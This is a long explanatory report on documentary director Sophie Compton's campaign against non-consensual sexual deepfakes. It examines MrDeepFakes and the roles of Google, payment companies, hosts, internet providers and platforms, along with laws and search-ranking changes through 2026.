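# Sophie Compton on the responsibility of search engines and platforms for deepfake abuse

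## Sophie Compton, MrDeepFakes and her case against the companies that serve such sites

Sophie Compton is a British documentary director who campaigns against deepfake abuse, meaning sexual images or video made with AI that show a real person without their consent. She directed *Another Body* (2023) with Reuben Hamlyn, a film about a student who finds such videos of herself online, and co-founded the campaign My Image My Choice. Newspapers usually write "deepfake pornography", but many campaigners reject the phrase because "pornography" suggests that the person shown agreed to take part. Much of Compton's argument concerns dedicated sites, whose main purpose is to host or trade this material. She argues that these sites survive because ordinary companies send them visitors, carry their traffic and process their payments.

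### From 4chan to a campaign

Compton worked in theatre before she made films. AIDC's *Sophie Compton*, a profile from an Australian documentary conference, credits her with six plays as producer or director. According to Kent (2024) in *We Need A Digital #MeToo*, her interest in deepfakes began in 2020, when she came across forums for them on 4chan, an anonymous message board. She recalled in Dazed's *Another Body*, an October 2023 magazine interview with both directors, that she and Hamlyn then spent about three months there, following what the users made and how they talked about it. She told another interviewer, Anne Brodie, that the first weeks in those threads were "profoundly disturbing".

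The directors found the subject of their film, a Connecticut student it calls Taylor Klein, by running a reverse image search on a deepfake from 4chan. Taylor and a fellow student whose face also appears in pornographic deepfakes work out that a former friend probably made them. Taylor goes to the police and learns that making such videos is legal in her state. Officers eventually call the man, who neither confirms nor denies making the videos, and they take no further action.

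The film hides Taylor's identity with a deepfake that puts her real expressions on another person's face. Compton does not object to that use of the technology. She told Rodgers, in *The rise of AI 'porn'*, an article from late 2024, that she and her colleagues saw "a problem of the internet architecture" and of unregulated online spaces. By her account, a small, technically skilled group on 4chan and Reddit developed deepfake abuse, realised during the pandemic that nobody was pursuing them, and found that they could make money from it.

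### MrDeepFakes

MrDeepFakes, for years the largest public community for sexual deepfakes, best fits this account. Many of its members came from r/deepfakes, one of the earliest forums for the material, which had more than 90,000 subscribers and was devoted to swapping famous women's faces onto pornographic performers. They moved to the new independent site after Reddit closed the forum under public pressure in February 2018, as Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian recount in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026).

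MrDeepFakes combined a video site that anyone could browse with a forum where members taught each other to make deepfakes and bought and sold them. For *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace*, Han, Li and colleagues (2024) collected its public pages in October and November 2023. They counted 42,986 videos with more than 1.5 billion total views. The videos showed 3,803 people whom the uploaders had named. Of the 1,880 accounts that had posted anything, 657 had uploaded over 95% of the videos.

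The site's rules allowed only celebrities as targets and set a minimum number of social media followers, but moderators seem to have enforced them loosely. Han and colleagues examined the 1,942 most frequent targets, 95.3% of whom were women. They found that 271 fell far short of the follower minimum, including 29 for whom they could find no online presence.

Researchers counted 830 requests for paid videos on the forum. Sellers rarely named a price in public, but when they did, it averaged $87.50. One buyer requested a video of someone described as the buyer's partner, supplied a few photos, and later thanked the seller for finishing within a week. The count excludes deals arranged in private messages, so the real trade was probably larger.

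### The companies behind one visit

Suppose that in 2023 someone in the United States wants to see a fake sex video of an actress but doesn't know where to look, so they type her name and "deepfake" into Google. According to Ding and colleagues, the independent researcher Genevieve Oh tried this kind of search with 100 public figures, and 99.69% of her searches returned a dedicated deepfake site on the first page. The search engine brings in people who had never heard of the site, which the site could hardly do for itself.

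When a visitor clicks on the result, a name server, often run by the visitor's internet provider, translates the site's address into a machine's IP address. The request then travels through the provider's network. The provider can refuse to translate the address or to carry the traffic, but visitors can get round either measure with a VPN, a service that routes traffic through another network.

The request then reaches a hosting provider, a company that stores a website's files or delivers them to visitors. Many sites use two providers, one that stores the original files and a delivery network that keeps copies on machines closer to visitors. If both withdraw and no other company replaces them, the site won't load. MrDeepFakes closed in May 2025 with a notice attributing the closure to the loss of "a critical service provider", according to Michigan Public's *Major deepfake porn site shuts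 down* (2025).

Visitors to MrDeepFakes could watch videos for free but paid to download them, tip their makers or order new ones. The major payment companies were less directly involved than Compton's general account suggests. MrDeepFakes sold its own tokens through a cryptocurrency processor, at $1.99 in Bitcoin for a hundred, and Visa and Mastercard apparently had no direct part in those sales. Well-known payment companies were involved indirectly, through the sellers. About 35% of the videos had links to outside websites in their descriptions, and Han and colleagues found that roughly half of the links went to payment or subscription pages, on services that included PayPal and Patreon.

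### "No editorial function"

In the Dazed interview, Hamlyn said that Google drove people to the sites, that YouTube carried tutorials, and that Verizon had blocked MrDeepFakes for a while and then unblocked it. Compton said that Google, Facebook and others claim to have no "editorial function" and to make no decisions about what to prioritise. She called this "just completely untrue", because they make such decisions all the time.

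Compton is plainly right about how search works. A search engine ranks pages, and its makers can change the ranking. Kristof (2024), in *The Deepfake Porn of Kids and Celebrities That Gets Millions of Views*, put the same search terms into three engines. Explicit videos involving female celebrities made up seven of Google's top ten video results and all ten of Bing's, while Yahoo returned none. This shows that a different result was possible, though one search by one columnist can't establish how the engines usually behave.

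Google had already banned deepfake makers from training models on Colab, its free computing service, in May 2022. Members of MrDeepFakes complained about the ban and then worked to evade it.

Compton told Dazed that sites dedicated to deepfakes "should absolutely not be allowed to exist". She had "major reservations" about closing whole forums such as 4chan, because she doubted that it would achieve much and thought there would always be horrible forums. She wanted Google to stop promoting them and suggested that 4chan might do more to police its own communities. She supported making deepfake abuse a crime, but was reluctant to see the law applied to individual makers, and asked whether imprisoning someone like the man in her film would really solve the problem.

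Treating dedicated sites differently from general forums is easy to defend in principle, but a lot of the material is on general forums. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied a large forum, which they don't name, for sexual media of all kinds. Its section for AI fakes alone had 12,151 contributors and 104,418 posts, compared with 1,880 contributors and 48,734 posts on all of MrDeepFakes in the earlier count. A policy aimed only at dedicated sites would not remove this forum. Compton's remedy for such forums is moderation, which depends on owners who may not want to moderate.

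Her doubt about punishing makers also looks a little too strong. She told Dazed that police were very unlikely to catch people who hide behind VPNs, which is a fair worry. But if 657 accounts produced nearly everything on the largest site, a modest number of successful cases could matter a good deal. When forum members asked in February 2024 about a possible US federal ban, a MrDeepFakes staff member replied that it would be a chance to "finally do something else with my life", though this is one post and perhaps not sincere.

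Lawmakers have gone further than she seemed inclined to go. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes it a crime in England and Wales to deliberately create an intimate image of someone without their consent, or to ask someone else to do so, though only the lower criminal courts can try the offence (Bailie, 2026, *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*).

### Section 230 and the summit of March 2024

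The companies also have a legal defence in the United States. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of material that someone else supplied. A woman who appears in a fake video may be able to sue the user who uploaded it, if she can identify them, but she generally cannot sue the website that shows it or the search engine that lists it.

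Companies do not have to be neutral to keep their immunity, though people often read the law that way. Another clause of Section 230 protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith, so a company can rank, demote or delete content and remain immune. Google would not have lost its immunity by acting against MrDeepFakes. Even if Compton is right that companies make editorial decisions, this does not expose them to lawsuits.

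My Image My Choice took up the legal question at a two-day online summit that Compton opened in March 2024. Williams (2024) reports in *AI Experts, Officials, and Survivors Talk Policy Solutions* that, according to a study the campaign commissioned, the number of known sexual deepfakes on the open internet had risen from just over 14,000 in 2019 to more than 270,000.

Hany Farid, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, responded that Google could simply enforce its existing terms of service more aggressively. He also said Congress should change the companies' financial incentives by amending Section 230 so that "you don't get off the hook just because you're a tech company". Norma Buster, from a law firm that represents victims, objected that this protection is unfair because people harmed by a company in any other industry can at least take it to court. Kristof similarly argued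 that week that civil liability would do more than criminal laws, which are easy to pass but hard to enforce.

This is a better argument than the one about editorial functions, because it does not depend on showing that the companies contradict themselves. But removing an immunity does not create a right to sue, so a victim would still need a law that the company had broken. Carrie Goldberg, the founder of Buster's firm, told the summit that only about a dozen states then had laws against making or distributing sexual deepfakes. Another lawyer there, Ann Olivarius, thought the United States would have to restrict some speech that the First Amendment now protects, which is much harder to do than amending Section 230.

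Congress has since passed the Take It Down Act of 2025, which requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a report. Ding and colleagues read it as covering only the places where people post such images, which leaves out search engines, hosts and payment companies. They also read 63 state laws on the subject and found five that explicitly target any technology company.

### Ranking, hosting and taking payment

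Compton treats all these companies as helpers of the same abuse. They do help, but that doesn't by itself make them equally responsible. A company's responsibility should depend on what it knows about the site, what it gains from serving it, how much the site relies on it, and what else would be lost if it withdrew.

By those tests, the case against internet providers is the weakest. A provider carries whatever its customers request, earns nothing specifically from any one site, and would have to become a general gatekeeper, which many people would not want.

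A payment company is closer to the abuse because it has a contract with the seller and takes a cut of the sale. Once someone has told it about the seller, it can't easily claim to be uninvolved. But its withdrawal may have less effect where buyers can already pay in Bitcoin.

The difference between dedicated sites and forums matters most for hosting. A host that learns what MrDeepFakes is has little reason to keep serving it, because almost nothing of value would be lost, but cutting off 4chan would also remove the manga and anime threads that Hamlyn described to Dazed as "quite sweet". Sites that lose their host can also find another. Han and colleagues warn that some companies specialise in serving customers everyone else has dropped, which has weakened similar campaigns against other kinds of online abuse. They still see some value in such pressure, because the Colab ban raised the cost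 of making deepfakes and may have deterred less determined people.

I think the search engine bears the most responsibility of the four. It selects what to show, it can act against one site without affecting any other, and a site that depends on curious strangers has few other ways to reach them. People who want the companies to do more still disagree about what search engines should do. Farid and the disinformation researcher Nina Jankowicz told the summit that dedicated sites should be deindexed, or removed from search results entirely. Clare McGlynn, a law professor at Durham University who helped to draft a British bill against deepfake abuse, told Rodgers that she did not expect a clearer law to get every such site deindexed. She wanted companies such as Google to be much more active in downranking them, which would push them lower in the results but leave them findable.

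## Google and other search engines: the demand to stop leading people to the sites

It is unclear from Compton's own words whether she wants search engines to deindex the sites or only to downrank them. When she told Dazed that "Google shouldn't be promoting those sites", she was talking about forums in general, so she may have meant places like 4chan as well as dedicated sites. Google could also stop promoting a site either by ranking it lower or by removing it from results. In another interview from late 2023, Mullen's *Another Body Shows the Darker Side of Deepfakes and AI*, she described Google, the card companies and internet providers as the "infrastructure" that allows people to find and reach the sites, but she didn't say what Google should do. Hamlyn told Mullen that a criminal law would help campaigners press Google to stop directing people to deepfakes.

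The campaign's petition, My Image My Choice's *#BlockMrDeepfakes and the 9500+ websites dedicated to image-based sexual abuse*, is more definite. Its organisers wrote that search engines like Google "could block these sites", and demanded that companies do so "right now". A search engine can block a site only by leaving it out of its results, so they are asking for whole sites to be deindexed. The petition has more than 58,000 signatures and does not mention downranking. Compton co-founded the campaign and presumably agrees with the petition, but the wording is the campaign's.

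The organisers complained that MrDeepFakes was the first Google result for "deepfake porn". Narayanan (2024) described much the same problem that March in *The UK's Online Safety Act Is Not Enough To Address Non-Consensual Deepfake*. People who searched for the general phrase, without adding a word like "watch", would probably get abuse sites as their first three to five results, usually with no Wikipedia entry, news article or help for victims among them.

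*Reclaim the Domain*, a campaign page from the American women's group UltraViolet, explicitly demands that Google deindex every site dedicated to hosting or making sexual deepfakes. The group also wants Google to reserve the top three results for factual sources about the harm and for help for survivors. In *Deepfake Nudes and Why Google Must Act*, McGlynn (2023) asked only for de-ranking, yet she sent readers to My Image My Choice's petition in the same post. Campaigners don't seem to have thought the difference worth arguing over.

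### Removing a link, downranking a site and deindexing it

To get a single link removed, the woman in the video usually has to find the page herself, send Google its address and wait for a decision. If Google agrees, it removes the page from its results, but the video stays on the site. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), an American group that campaigns against pornography and sexual abuse, described how the process worked before Google simplified it. The form required the person's full name, the addresses of the page and the search result, and screenshots, so victims had to make another copy of the images. A decision could take several days, and Google's moderators sometimes refused.

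Many women used copyright law instead, which can work if they own the footage that someone altered. Candid.Technology's *Deepfake content surge sparks urgent action from Google* reports that by March 2024 Google had received more than 13,000 copyright complaints about deepfake sites, covering almost 30,000 pages, and that about 82% of the complaints led to removals. In a June 2024 letter to Google, published by the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024), Senator Dick Durbin noted that the company had removed over 11,000 pages from one site. He called removal tools valuable but objected that Google could not "place the onus on harmed individuals". His objection is hard to dispute, since Google has upheld thousands of complaints against one site and still waits for the next complaint before it acts.

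Google can downrank a site without receiving a complaint. Changing how it scores the site can lower all the site's pages in search results at once, though someone who clicks through several pages of results or searches for the site by name may still reach it.

Deindexing is also Google's decision alone. It protects women who don't know that anyone has made a deepfake of them and so can't ask for its removal. But the site stays online, and people can still reach it by typing its address, following a link from a forum or using another search engine. The owners can also move to a new address, which Google then has to find and deindex too.

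### How many visitors come from search

Bloomberg reported in 2023, using traffic estimates from the company Similarweb, that Google was the largest single source of visits to the 20 biggest deepfake sites. Google's share was almost half in mid-2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Moves Deepfake Porn Sites Lower in Its Search Rankings* (2024). According to Durbin's letter, search engines sent 25.2 million visits to the top five sites in July 2023, and monthly traffic to the top 20 had grown by 285% in three years.

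My Image My Choice gives a higher figure. According to Ali (2025), in *Deconstructing deepfake abuse*, the campaign says 68% of the traffic to the top 40 dedicated sites comes from Google. The figure is from the study the campaign commissioned, which also counted the 270,000 videos. Durbin put the views of such videos at almost four billion. Ali does not explain how the researchers measured the traffic or in which months. UltraViolet repeats the number as "at least 68%" and applies it to dedicated sites in general, although the original figure covers only the top 40.

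Indicator, a publication about online deception, reported in August 2024 that MrDeepFakes had received 60% of its June traffic from organic search, meaning unpaid results on any search engine.

These shares differ partly because Bloomberg's covers traffic from Google to 20 sites, while Indicator's covers traffic from all search engines to one site, MrDeepFakes. Google handles 80% to 90% of searches by some estimates. If MrDeepFakes visitors used Google at the same rate, about 48% to 54% of the site's traffic came from Google, which is close to Bloomberg's figure.

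The campaign's 68% is for Google alone, so it is higher than "almost half." The longer list of sites may account for some of the gap, because small sites have fewer regulars and probably depend more on new visitors. If the researchers averaged the percentages for 40 sites instead of adding up the visits, a tiny site would have counted as much as MrDeepFakes, which could also explain part of the gap. "Almost half" is the safer number to quote for Google, and it is enough to support Compton's argument.

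None of these shares measures exactly how much a site depends on search engines. A man who already knows a site and types its name into Google counts as a search visitor, though he would probably find it anyway. But a regular visitor who now goes straight to the site may have discovered it through Google years ago.

Nudify tools seem to rely on search somewhat less. *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, identified 181 such websites with more than 40 million unique visitors a month. Direct visits made up 52.4% of traffic to the ten largest. Direct visits usually include those whose origin an analytics company can't identify, such as many from messaging apps, so the figure doesn't mean that half the visitors already knew the address.

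Bing did even worse than Google in Kristof's comparison, but he found no such problem with Yahoo. Kristof pointed out that Google already puts a helpline first when someone asks how to kill themselves. Cathy Edwards, a vice president for search at Google, replied that the company was developing more safeguards. A Microsoft spokeswoman mentioned a removal form and encouraged people to adjust their safe search settings. Those settings don't help the woman in the video, because they only hide it from the person searching.

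### What Google changed in 2024

In May 2024, after months of lobbying by victims and campaigners, a Google spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was lowering deepfake porn in its search rankings. The Star's *Google moves deepfake porn sites lower in its search rankings* (2024) reported that the sites still appeared in results and that some victims' advocates called the change too little, too late.

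Google's lowering of the sites' rankings does seem to have reduced search traffic to them. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Lowers Search Rankings Of Deepfake Porn Sites* (2024) quotes Bloomberg's article, which used Similarweb data on visits from all search engines. Desktop search traffic to MrDeepFakes in the first ten days of May was 21% below its average for the previous six months, and traffic to the second most popular site was down 25%. Semrush, another analytics company, recorded an 11% drop in MrDeepFakes's visibility on Google between April and May.

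Both sites fell by similar amounts, as one would expect from a ranking change. But ten days is a short period, and the figures leave out phones. The six months before May included January 2024, when fake nudes of Taylor Swift spread widely and probably sent more people looking for deepfakes. If so, the baseline was unusually high, which makes the drop look bigger than it was.

The percentage fall in search traffic also overstates the fall in a site's total traffic. For example, if a site gets 1,000 visits a day, 600 of them from search, and search visits fall by 21%, it loses 126 visits, or about 13% of the total (0.60 × 0.21 = 0.126). If every search engine deindexed the site, it would lose up to 600 visits a day, though some of those people would find another way in. These percentages can't be combined to estimate what MrDeepFakes lost, because the 21% covers only desktop visits in May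 and the 60% comes from June. But search was still the site's main source of visitors in June, a month after Google had lowered its ranking.

Google announced larger changes on 31 July, which product manager Emma Higham described in a company blog post, *How we're addressing explicit fake content in Search* (Higham, 2024). When someone gets a fake image removed, Google will also look for duplicates and remove them. It will also try to filter all explicit results from similar searches about that person, including pages that nobody has reported. The filter is probably the most useful part for victims, because one successful request can affect everything an employer or classmate sees when they search for the victim's name.

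Google also changed its rankings. For searches that combine a person's name with a request for explicit fakes, it now tries to show news articles and other non-explicit pages when it has any. And it demotes whole sites that have had many removals for fake explicit images.

Higham wrote that the year's updates had cut exposure to explicit image results by more than 70% on "these types of queries", meaning searches for fakes of a named person. This is Google's own figure, and the post doesn't include the starting level or the period. The figure excludes searches without a name, such as the general phrase that Narayanan tried, and it measures what people see in image results, not visits to the sites, so it doesn't contradict the much smaller drop in traffic to MrDeepFakes in May. In 2026 PPC Land's *Google just made removing your explicit images from search way easier* credited the 70% to filters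 triggered by victims' removal requests, but Higham had linked it to the ranking updates.

Google was still not scanning for new deepfakes and would remove only those that a victim had successfully flagged, according to NBC Connecticut's *Google announces steps to combat nonconsensual sexually explicit deepfakes*. The penalty for whole sites also relies on victims, because Google demotes a site only after many successful complaints. A new site, or one full of women who don't know they are on it, may go unpunished for a long time.

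An early check supports this worry. A week after the announcement, Williams (2024), in *Big Tech May (Finally) Be Taking Explicit Deepfakes Seriously*, found that the changes seemed to work for stars like Taylor Swift and Scarlett Johansson, but deepfakes of less famous influencers still appeared in the first three pages of results. The design would produce roughly this result, since Google has many news articles to show about Swift and may have none about a student.

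Several campaigners still welcomed the changes. Dawn Hawkins, the head of NCOSE, called them a "huge win". The deepfake researcher Henry Ajder thought they would make the material much less visible, according to beSpacific's *Google is finally taking action to curb non-consensual deepfakes*, which quotes MIT Technology Review. Compton does not appear to have commented publicly on either the May or the July changes. Kent's profile of her, published three weeks after the May announcement, doesn't mention Google.

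### The argument over deindexing

Higham said Google's main difficulty is the technical challenge search engines face in telling explicit fakes from real, consensual explicit material, such as an actor's nude scenes. Mistakes would hide lawful work, including that of pornographic performers who depend on people finding them.

The concern is reasonable, because some of Google's critics want it to hide far more than deepfakes. NCOSE also objects to Google sending people to Pornhub and OnlyFans, and wants it to consider keeping pornography sites off the first page of results for a range of other searches. That pressure gives Google good reason to want a narrow rule.

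But a narrow rule for dedicated sites would avoid the technical problem of judging one video at a time. MrDeepFakes, for example, was identifiable from its name. Google already accepts the principle of judging whole sites. Higham wrote that many removals from one site were "a pretty strong signal" about the rest of its pages, but the company only demotes such sites. Compton answers the companies' claim of neutrality by saying that they make editorial decisions all the time, and in this case her reply is hard to rebut.

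Since 2021, NCOSE has asked Google to remove specific sites entirely from its search results. It compares this with Google's action that year against "slander sites", which publish unverified accusations about people, often to charge for taking them down. That action shows that Google can act against a type of site when it wants to, but it is a weaker precedent for deindexing than NCOSE suggests, because Google mainly lowered those sites in searches for people's names.

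The campaign's demand to deindex sites seems right for those dedicated to deepfakes. One argument for only downranking them is that a victim who searches for her own name might never discover a deepfake on a deindexed site or report it to the police. But deindexing would also make it harder to find for the people she would least like to see it, and investigators who know the sites can visit them directly. For a general forum or a large pornography site, where deepfakes sit among lawful material, removing individual links and downranking are better.

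### Removal tools and campaigns since 2025

Former Google employees told Wired in 2024 that their superiors had repeatedly refused to use StopNCII, according to Williams. StopNCII is a British charity's service that lets adults turn an intimate image into a hash, a digital fingerprint that companies can use to recognise the image without receiving a copy. Meta, TikTok and Reddit already used it.

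Google changed its position in September 2025, when Hunt (2025) promised in *Developing a new partnership to combat non-consensual intimate imagery on Search* that the company would start using the hashes over the following months to find and remove images proactively. Advocates considered this significant but overdue, according to The Star's *Google plans partnership to fight nonconsensual images* (2025).

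Hashes should help most with a private photo that the victim already has. They are less suited to deepfakes, because she can't make a hash of a fake she has never seen, and each new fake needs its own hash. NCOSE has also warned that altered copies may escape detection.

In February 2026 Google simplified its removal process, as Wong (2026) announced in *A simpler way to remove explicit images from Search*. People can report several images in one request and choose whether Google filters explicit results from similar searches. Making the filter optional is sensible, since a performer may want a deepfake removed without hiding her own work. These tools have considerably reduced the work for each victim, but victims still have to know what has happened before they can use them.

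They also do little about nudify tools, which mostly don't host the images their users make, so victims have nothing to report. Indicator welcomed the July 2024 changes but pointed this out immediately. It also ran nine searches related to AI undressing and found 15 different ads, although Google had promised to ban ads for such services. That November, Amoakuh (2024), in *UK search engines are now promoting tutorials on how to create deepfake*, reported that journalists at Glamour magazine had found Google, Bing and Yahoo all showing tutorials for making deepfakes.

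The tools were still easy to find in 2025. For ISD's *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online*, researchers tried three common search terms on Google, Yahoo and Bing, and every search returned at least one route to a tool within the first 20 results. On Bing, tools came first each time. Yahoo's clean result in Kristof's test evidently didn't hold for these searches. State Attorneys General (2025) complained to all three companies that they gave no warnings. The Fuller Project, a newsroom that reports on women, cited research by the Danish organisation Digitalt Ansvar to argue that Google had failed to keep a 2024 pledge to remove or bury links to nudify tools. Higham's post, at least, contains no such pledge, since it covers fake images and the sites that show them.

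Deindexing dedicated deepfake sites would not remove every harmful result from searches for a victim's name either. Toma reported in 2025 on an Indian woman whose former partner had allegedly made money from AI-generated explicit images of her. Within a week of his arrest, 59 of the 109 Google results for her name were spam pages that led to pornographic and gambling websites. Deindexing a list of deepfake sites would not have removed these pages, whose makers were exploiting public interest in the case.

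The newest campaigns are mostly about app stores. In January 2026, UltraViolet's *Coalition of 28 Digital Rights, Child Safety, and Women's Rights Organizations* (2026) asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to remove X and the chatbot Grok from the Play Store, because people were using Grok to make sexual images of real women and children. In May, UltraViolet Action's *Open Letter Signed by Coalition of 54 Organizations Demands AGs Hold Apple* (2026) urged attorneys general to hold Apple and Google to account for nudify apps. UltraViolet still wants the sites deindexed, but people who have a nudify app on their phone don't need to search for a site. It is also harder for Google to claim neutrality about its store than about its search results, because Play Store rules already ban apps that make sexual deepfakes.

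## Payment companies, hosts, internet providers and social platforms: the demand to cut off services

The organisers of the #BlockMrDeepfakes petition want companies besides Google to act. My Image My Choice accuses Google, Visa and the American telecoms company Verizon of "enabling and profiting off of this abuse", and argues that all three could block the sites. It also calls on governments to block them, but doesn't say under what law. The petition had 58,023 signatures in May 2026, a year after MrDeepFakes closed.

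The organisers mainly argue that these companies "already have policies about harmful content", so they have no good reason to exclude this abuse from those policies. This argument works well against Visa, which has rules about what its cards can pay for, but less well against Verizon, which has a contract with the person browsing and usually none with the site.

The campaign targets more than deepfakes. The 9,500 sites in the petition's title include some that trade real private photos, such as one where users look for victims by town, college or school.

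### Payments

When someone pays a website by card, a processor such as Stripe handles the sale for the seller, while a card network such as Visa passes the payment between banks and sets rules for everyone involved. So Visa can shut out a seller it has never dealt with by making the processor drop that seller.

In 2022 Visa's chief executive, Al Kelly, said its rules "explicitly and unequivocally prohibit" paying for content that depicts nonconsensual sexual behaviour, according to Movieguide's *Major Credit Card Companies Enable Purchase of Explicit Deepfakes*. Mastercard has a similar rule. The wording fits deepfakes badly because a typical deepfake puts a woman's face on a performer who agreed to the scene, so a seller could argue that the behaviour was consensual. Visa could fix this by adding a sentence about the person whose face appears.

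In 2024 NBC News found that a subscription site for celebrity deepfakes was advertising payment by Visa, Mastercard or cryptocurrency. NBC's reporters bought 900 videos there for $15, according to Deepfake Watch's *Visa, Mastercard Complicit In Deepfake Porn* (2024). The site's search didn't list the sellers, and their pages were behind hidden links and a paywall, so anyone checking the site on a card company's behalf would have seen little without paying.

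Han and colleagues list the same subscription site among those that MrDeepFakes uploaders linked to. Card payments therefore probably funded some of these uploaders, even though MrDeepFakes sold its own tokens for Bitcoin. Nobody has measured how much money reached them this way.

On 22 August 2025, 47 attorneys general from US states and territories wrote to Visa, Mastercard, American Express, PayPal, Google and Apple, making much the same argument as the petition. They noted that payment companies had already stopped serving other sellers of harmful content. They asked each company to explain how it finds and cuts off sellers of deepfake abuse and nudify tools, and to commit to doing more. They also wanted the companies to look for these sellers themselves instead of waiting for complaints.

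Payment Expert's *US Attorneys General press payments firms to act on AI image monetisation* (2025) explains that the letter asks the companies to enforce their own rules more strictly and creates no new legal duty. Some of the attorneys general sounded much tougher in public. The Idaho Attorney General told constituents that the companies must adopt safeguards or "face legal consequences". South Carolina Attorney General Alan Wilson promised to "hit them where it hurts" in his office's *Attorney General Alan Wilson demands payment platforms stop enabling predators* (2025). Neither named a law that the companies had broken.

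Most of the other evidence about payments concerns nudify tools rather than sites like MrDeepFakes. Nudify tools sell images by subscription or in bundles of credits, so they need a steady way to collect money. MrDeepFakes let people watch for free and could keep running with few paying customers.

Operators of nudify tools have worked hard to keep taking ordinary payments. Bellingcat's *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2024) traced four linked tools that had used or tried to use more than a dozen payment providers. In one scheme, customers bought a video game key on a well-known marketplace and received credits for making fake nudes, so the payment looked like a game sale. A PayPal account and a Stripe account closed after the reporters contacted the companies, and Patreon suspended a third. But the operators regularly rotated their payment options,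 so closing one account probably did little to disrupt them.

Many operators also use cryptocurrency, sometimes in ways that aren't obvious to the customer. ISD found Visa's name or logo on 19 of the 181 nudify sites it studied and Mastercard's on 14, but didn't check whether those sites could take the cards. In a closer look at 28 sites, it found that card options led through cryptocurrency intermediaries. The customer sees a familiar checkout page, but the seller receives cryptocurrency, and the card company may have trouble identifying the seller. At least four of the 28 sites also accepted Telegram Stars, a currency that people buy through Apple's or Google's app store and spend inside the messaging app.

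Pressure from payment companies has had its clearest effect on Civitai, a site for sharing AI image models. Some of the models are small add-ons, trained on a handful of photos, that let an image generator reproduce one person's face. Anyone who downloads one can make as many fakes of that person as they like.

Civitai first stopped people from earning money from content showing real people and made that content harder to find. It lost its card processor anyway in May 2025, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. That month it banned all AI models of real people, citing the payment companies and new laws in the United States and Europe. In *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, 404 Media expected the ban to significantly hamper the making of deepfake abuse, at least for a while.

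Users had begun saving the models before the ban took effect. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that they uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, a much larger site for sharing AI tools. According to ISD, researchers have found nearly 35,000 models of real people since late 2022, mostly on public marketplaces. The two counts may not cover the same models, but users seem to have saved only a minority. Tensor.Art, another model-sharing site, also restricted models of celebrities under pressure from payment companies, which left people with fewer easy alternatives.

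### Hosting

The petition mentions no hosting provider, although MrDeepFakes later blamed its closure on losing a service provider. Farid, the Berkeley professor, told 404 Media that people should ask why cloud companies and Cloudflare support and profit from these services.

In 2025 the investigative researcher Santiago Lakatos led an audit of 85 nudify sites for Indicator. The sites' source code suggested that Amazon or Cloudflare hosted or delivered 62 of them (73%). Google let people sign in to 53 with their Google accounts. The sites could operate without this feature, but it makes signing up quicker and may make a disreputable site look safer.

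ISD found a similar concentration in 2026. Cloudflare served 104 of the 181 sites ISD examined, and another delivery company, Vercel, served 28. Cloudflare delivers a site's pages and protects the site from attackers who try to overwhelm it with traffic. If Cloudflare withdraws, the original files usually remain with another company, but the site may become slower and easier to attack until its owners find a replacement.

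Nudify sites can quickly replace providers that cut them off, because they run on software designed to be easily redeployed. Many also have sister sites. Among the 28 sites that ISD examined closely, matching icons linked many domains into at least 12 groups, each apparently run by one operator. A customer who loses one site may move to another run by the same operator. ISD therefore recommends that providers coordinate their action.

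A large video site is probably harder to move to a new host than a nudify tool. MrDeepFakes had almost 43,000 videos, and its owners would have needed a company willing to store and deliver all of them. Pressure on hosts may therefore work better against dedicated sites than it has against nudify tools.

ISD saw no sign that the infrastructure companies knew how these sites were using their services. That seems generous to Cloudflare, since Indicator had published its audit the year before. Indicator then reported in late 2025 that five of ten leading nudify sites were still using Cloudflare's services. Cloudflare can't be expected to inspect every customer, but it could at least have checked the ones journalists had identified.

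### Internet providers and the UK block

Hamlyn concluded in Dazed that every internet provider could block MrDeepFakes and was choosing not to, because Verizon had temporarily blocked it. He didn't say when Verizon blocked the site or why it lifted the block, and he gave no figures for visits. His account is evidence that an internet provider can block such a site, but not that blocking worked. Verizon's block would also have affected only its own customers.

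MrDeepFakes itself blocked visitors from the UK after the British government announced plans in April 2024 to make it a crime to create sexual deepfakes without consent. McGlynn (2024) reports in *New Criminal Offence to Create Deepfake Porn* that a notorious nudify tool soon did the same. People could still get in with a VPN, but McGlynn wanted to end easy access, and the block made access harder for casual visitors.

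The new offence wasn't introduced until February 2026 (McGlynn, 2026, *Image-Based Abuse Petition Delivered to 10 Downing Street*). The site had withdrawn almost two years earlier, presumably because its owners feared prosecution or more police attention. If the announcement did prompt the withdrawal, the kind of law that Compton was reluctant to use against individual makers can also influence the people who run the sites.

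In October 2023, Compton said she was "really curious" about whether the sites would still be accessible in the UK under the Online Safety Act, and how Google would respond to its new duties. She didn't predict that the act would close any sites. The act requires many online services to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, including intimate images shared without consent.

An answer came within six months for MrDeepFakes, though the immediate cause seems to have been the separate plan to criminalise creation. The law has made much less difference to nudify tools. ISD could still reach 163 of its 181 sites from the UK on 1 April 2026. Only two of them verified that users were adults, although Britain had required robust age checks for online pornography since July 2025.

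This is partly because the act mainly covered sharing images. McGlynn told Narayanan in 2024 that offering a tool for making deepfakes was not in itself unlawful, which made such sites harder to pursue. Narayanan also wanted the law to cover payment companies whose services help deepfake makers earn money. Two years later, ISD still considered oversight of payment systems and app stores too limited.

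### Social platforms

Facebook and Instagram have taken money to advertise nudify tools. In June 2025, Meta, which owns both, announced action against the promotion of such tools. ISD found more than 600 identical adverts that British users could have seen between April and July. Indicator found at least 9,156 adverts for 11 tools after 10 September, which brought its total for the year to more than 25,000.

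These figures count adverts and don't measure how many people saw or clicked on them. Still, Meta is hard to defend here, because it sells the adverts, has promised to keep these ones out, and could refuse them without removing anybody's lawful posts.

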